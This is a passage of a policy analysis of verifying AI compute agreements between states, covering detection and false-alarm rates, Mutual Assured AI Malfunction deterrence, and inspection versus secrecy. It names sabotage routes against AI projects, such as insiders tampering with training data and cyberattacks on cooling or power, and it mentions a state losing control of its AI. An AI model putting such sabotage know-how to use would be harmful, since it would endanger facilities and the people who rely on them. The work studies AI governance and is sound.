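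They describe the layers as largely independent and expect them to reinforce one another. States that combine layers must decide what standard of evidence to use. Suppose they use three independent layers, each with d = 0.6 and α = 0.1.

| Rule for an alarm | Combined d | Combined α | Ceiling when punishments hurt both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer gives a warning | 0.94 | 0.27 | 1.59 |
| At least two give a warning | 0.65 | 0.03 | 1.95 |
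| All three give a warning | 0.22 | 0.001 | 1.995 |

With the payoffs used here, the states should respond only when all three layers agree, although they would then miss 78% of violations in any one period. They might prefer the two-layer rule if a single undetected training run could be disastrous, since that rule catches three times as many violations for a small loss in value. These gains depend on the layers' errors being independent. If one mistake, such as a wrong list of a country's data centres, causes errors in all three layers, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a violation.

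National intelligence also breaks the assumption that both states see the same signal. A state may learn of a violation from a spy and keep quiet to protect the spy, or make an accusation that its rival cannot check. Wolitzky calls these differences in information the main difficulty in games with private monitoring, because the players no longer agree on what has happened and their plans may stop being best responses to one another. A joint inspectorate that announces its findings to both sides avoids this problem, even if its instruments are no better than the states' own.

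### Deterrence by sabotage

States that don't trust an agreement could threaten each other's data centres instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state racing for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether it loses control of its AI or keeps control and uses it against them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have little reason to start.

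Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers already face this situation. Sabotage is relatively easy, since insiders can tamper with training data and hackers can attack cooling systems or power plants. Building a data centre underground would help protect it, but could take three to five times as long and bring a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. This kind of deterrence doesn't need a treaty, which matters to them because they expect states to break unverified treaties.

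A rival must judge whether a project is dangerous before attacking, and it may be wrong. Suppose it starts with a 5% belief that a data centre is being used for a forbidden project, and its intelligence has a detection rate of d = 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of α = 0.1. After an alarm, Bayes' rule raises this belief to only 24%, so about three out of four attacks would hit a harmless data centre. The rival would still attack if it thought that ignoring a real project was at least 3.2 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. A government that believes its survival is at stake could easily think so. This fear makes its threat to attack credible, but it also makes attacks after false alarms more likely.

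Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this danger. States would agree on an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and covert sabotage and reaches missile strikes only near the top. Espionage lets a state check again before it attacks. In the example, a second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the belief from 24% to 65%. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous projects from data centres running ordinary consumer services. If inspections cut α to 0.01, a single alarm would raise the belief to 76%. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built far from cities, which would limit the harm from an attack whether or not it was justified.

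Covert sabotage creates another false-alarm problem. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps hide cyberattacks. A state whose training run fails therefore can't be sure why. It may mistake sabotage for bad luck and learn nothing from the attack, or it may retaliate against an innocent rival after a run that failed by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's willingness to attack to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads an attack, but the methods that are hardest to trace are also the easiest to misread.

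Sabotage could also serve as the punishment in a compute agreement. Suppose that if the agreement collapses, the states sabotage each other, which is worth −1 a period to each, instead of racing, which is worth 0. If the states would carry out this threat, even the weak test with d = 0.2 deters cheating. But the harsher punishment doesn't raise the ceiling on the agreement's value, which depends only on the error rates. The agreement is still worth at most 1 a period, and each false alarm has a 56% chance of starting the sabotage.

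Deterrence may also be temporary, since technological advances can undermine it (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, cited in Gan). Sabotage works best against a few large data centres, and a state that could train dangerous systems in many small ones would be much harder to stop this way. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to be permanent and expect the risk of sabotage to push states towards inspections, so deterrence and inspections may work better together than either would alone.

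### Inspection and secrecy

An inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal model designs, training data, military uses or weaknesses in a data centre's security. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a state's security. The threat of sabotage makes this worse, because a rival could use the inspectors' map of data centres to choose targets.

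Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, not the harm from exposed secrets. In his main example, monitoring costs 27 per unit, and the agreement can't start if it costs more than 47. So if exposed secrets added about three-quarters to the cost of monitoring, the countries would refuse an agreement they could otherwise accept.

Baker and colleagues look for ways to check compliance without giving inspectors access to code, data or models. Both states would examine the monitoring devices before installing them, and small computing clusters that both sides trust could analyse the results. Because some devices could also switch chips off, they suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. This would also prevent one party's false alarm from shutting down a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an idea they call speculative, in which AI systems would inspect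 code on site and report only whether a facility is building a forbidden model.

An inspecting system that reports only whether a state complied protects that state's secrets well, unless the report is wrong. To clear its name after a false alarm, an innocent state may have to reveal the code it wanted to hide. A guilty state can also refuse to reveal its code by citing the same need for secrecy. The states could agree in advance on a second check, used only after an alarm, that reveals more to a few people from a neutral country.

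The repeated game gives a rough estimate of the value of such a check. With one shared signal and punishments that hurt both states, more intrusive routine inspections that raised d from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the agreement's value from 1.8 to 1.875. A follow-up check that exposed most false alarms, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.02 while leaving d at 0.6, would increase it from 1.8 to 1.97. The follow-up check would add more than twice as much value, and a compliant state would have to reveal its secrets only after an alarm, which would happen in one period in ten.
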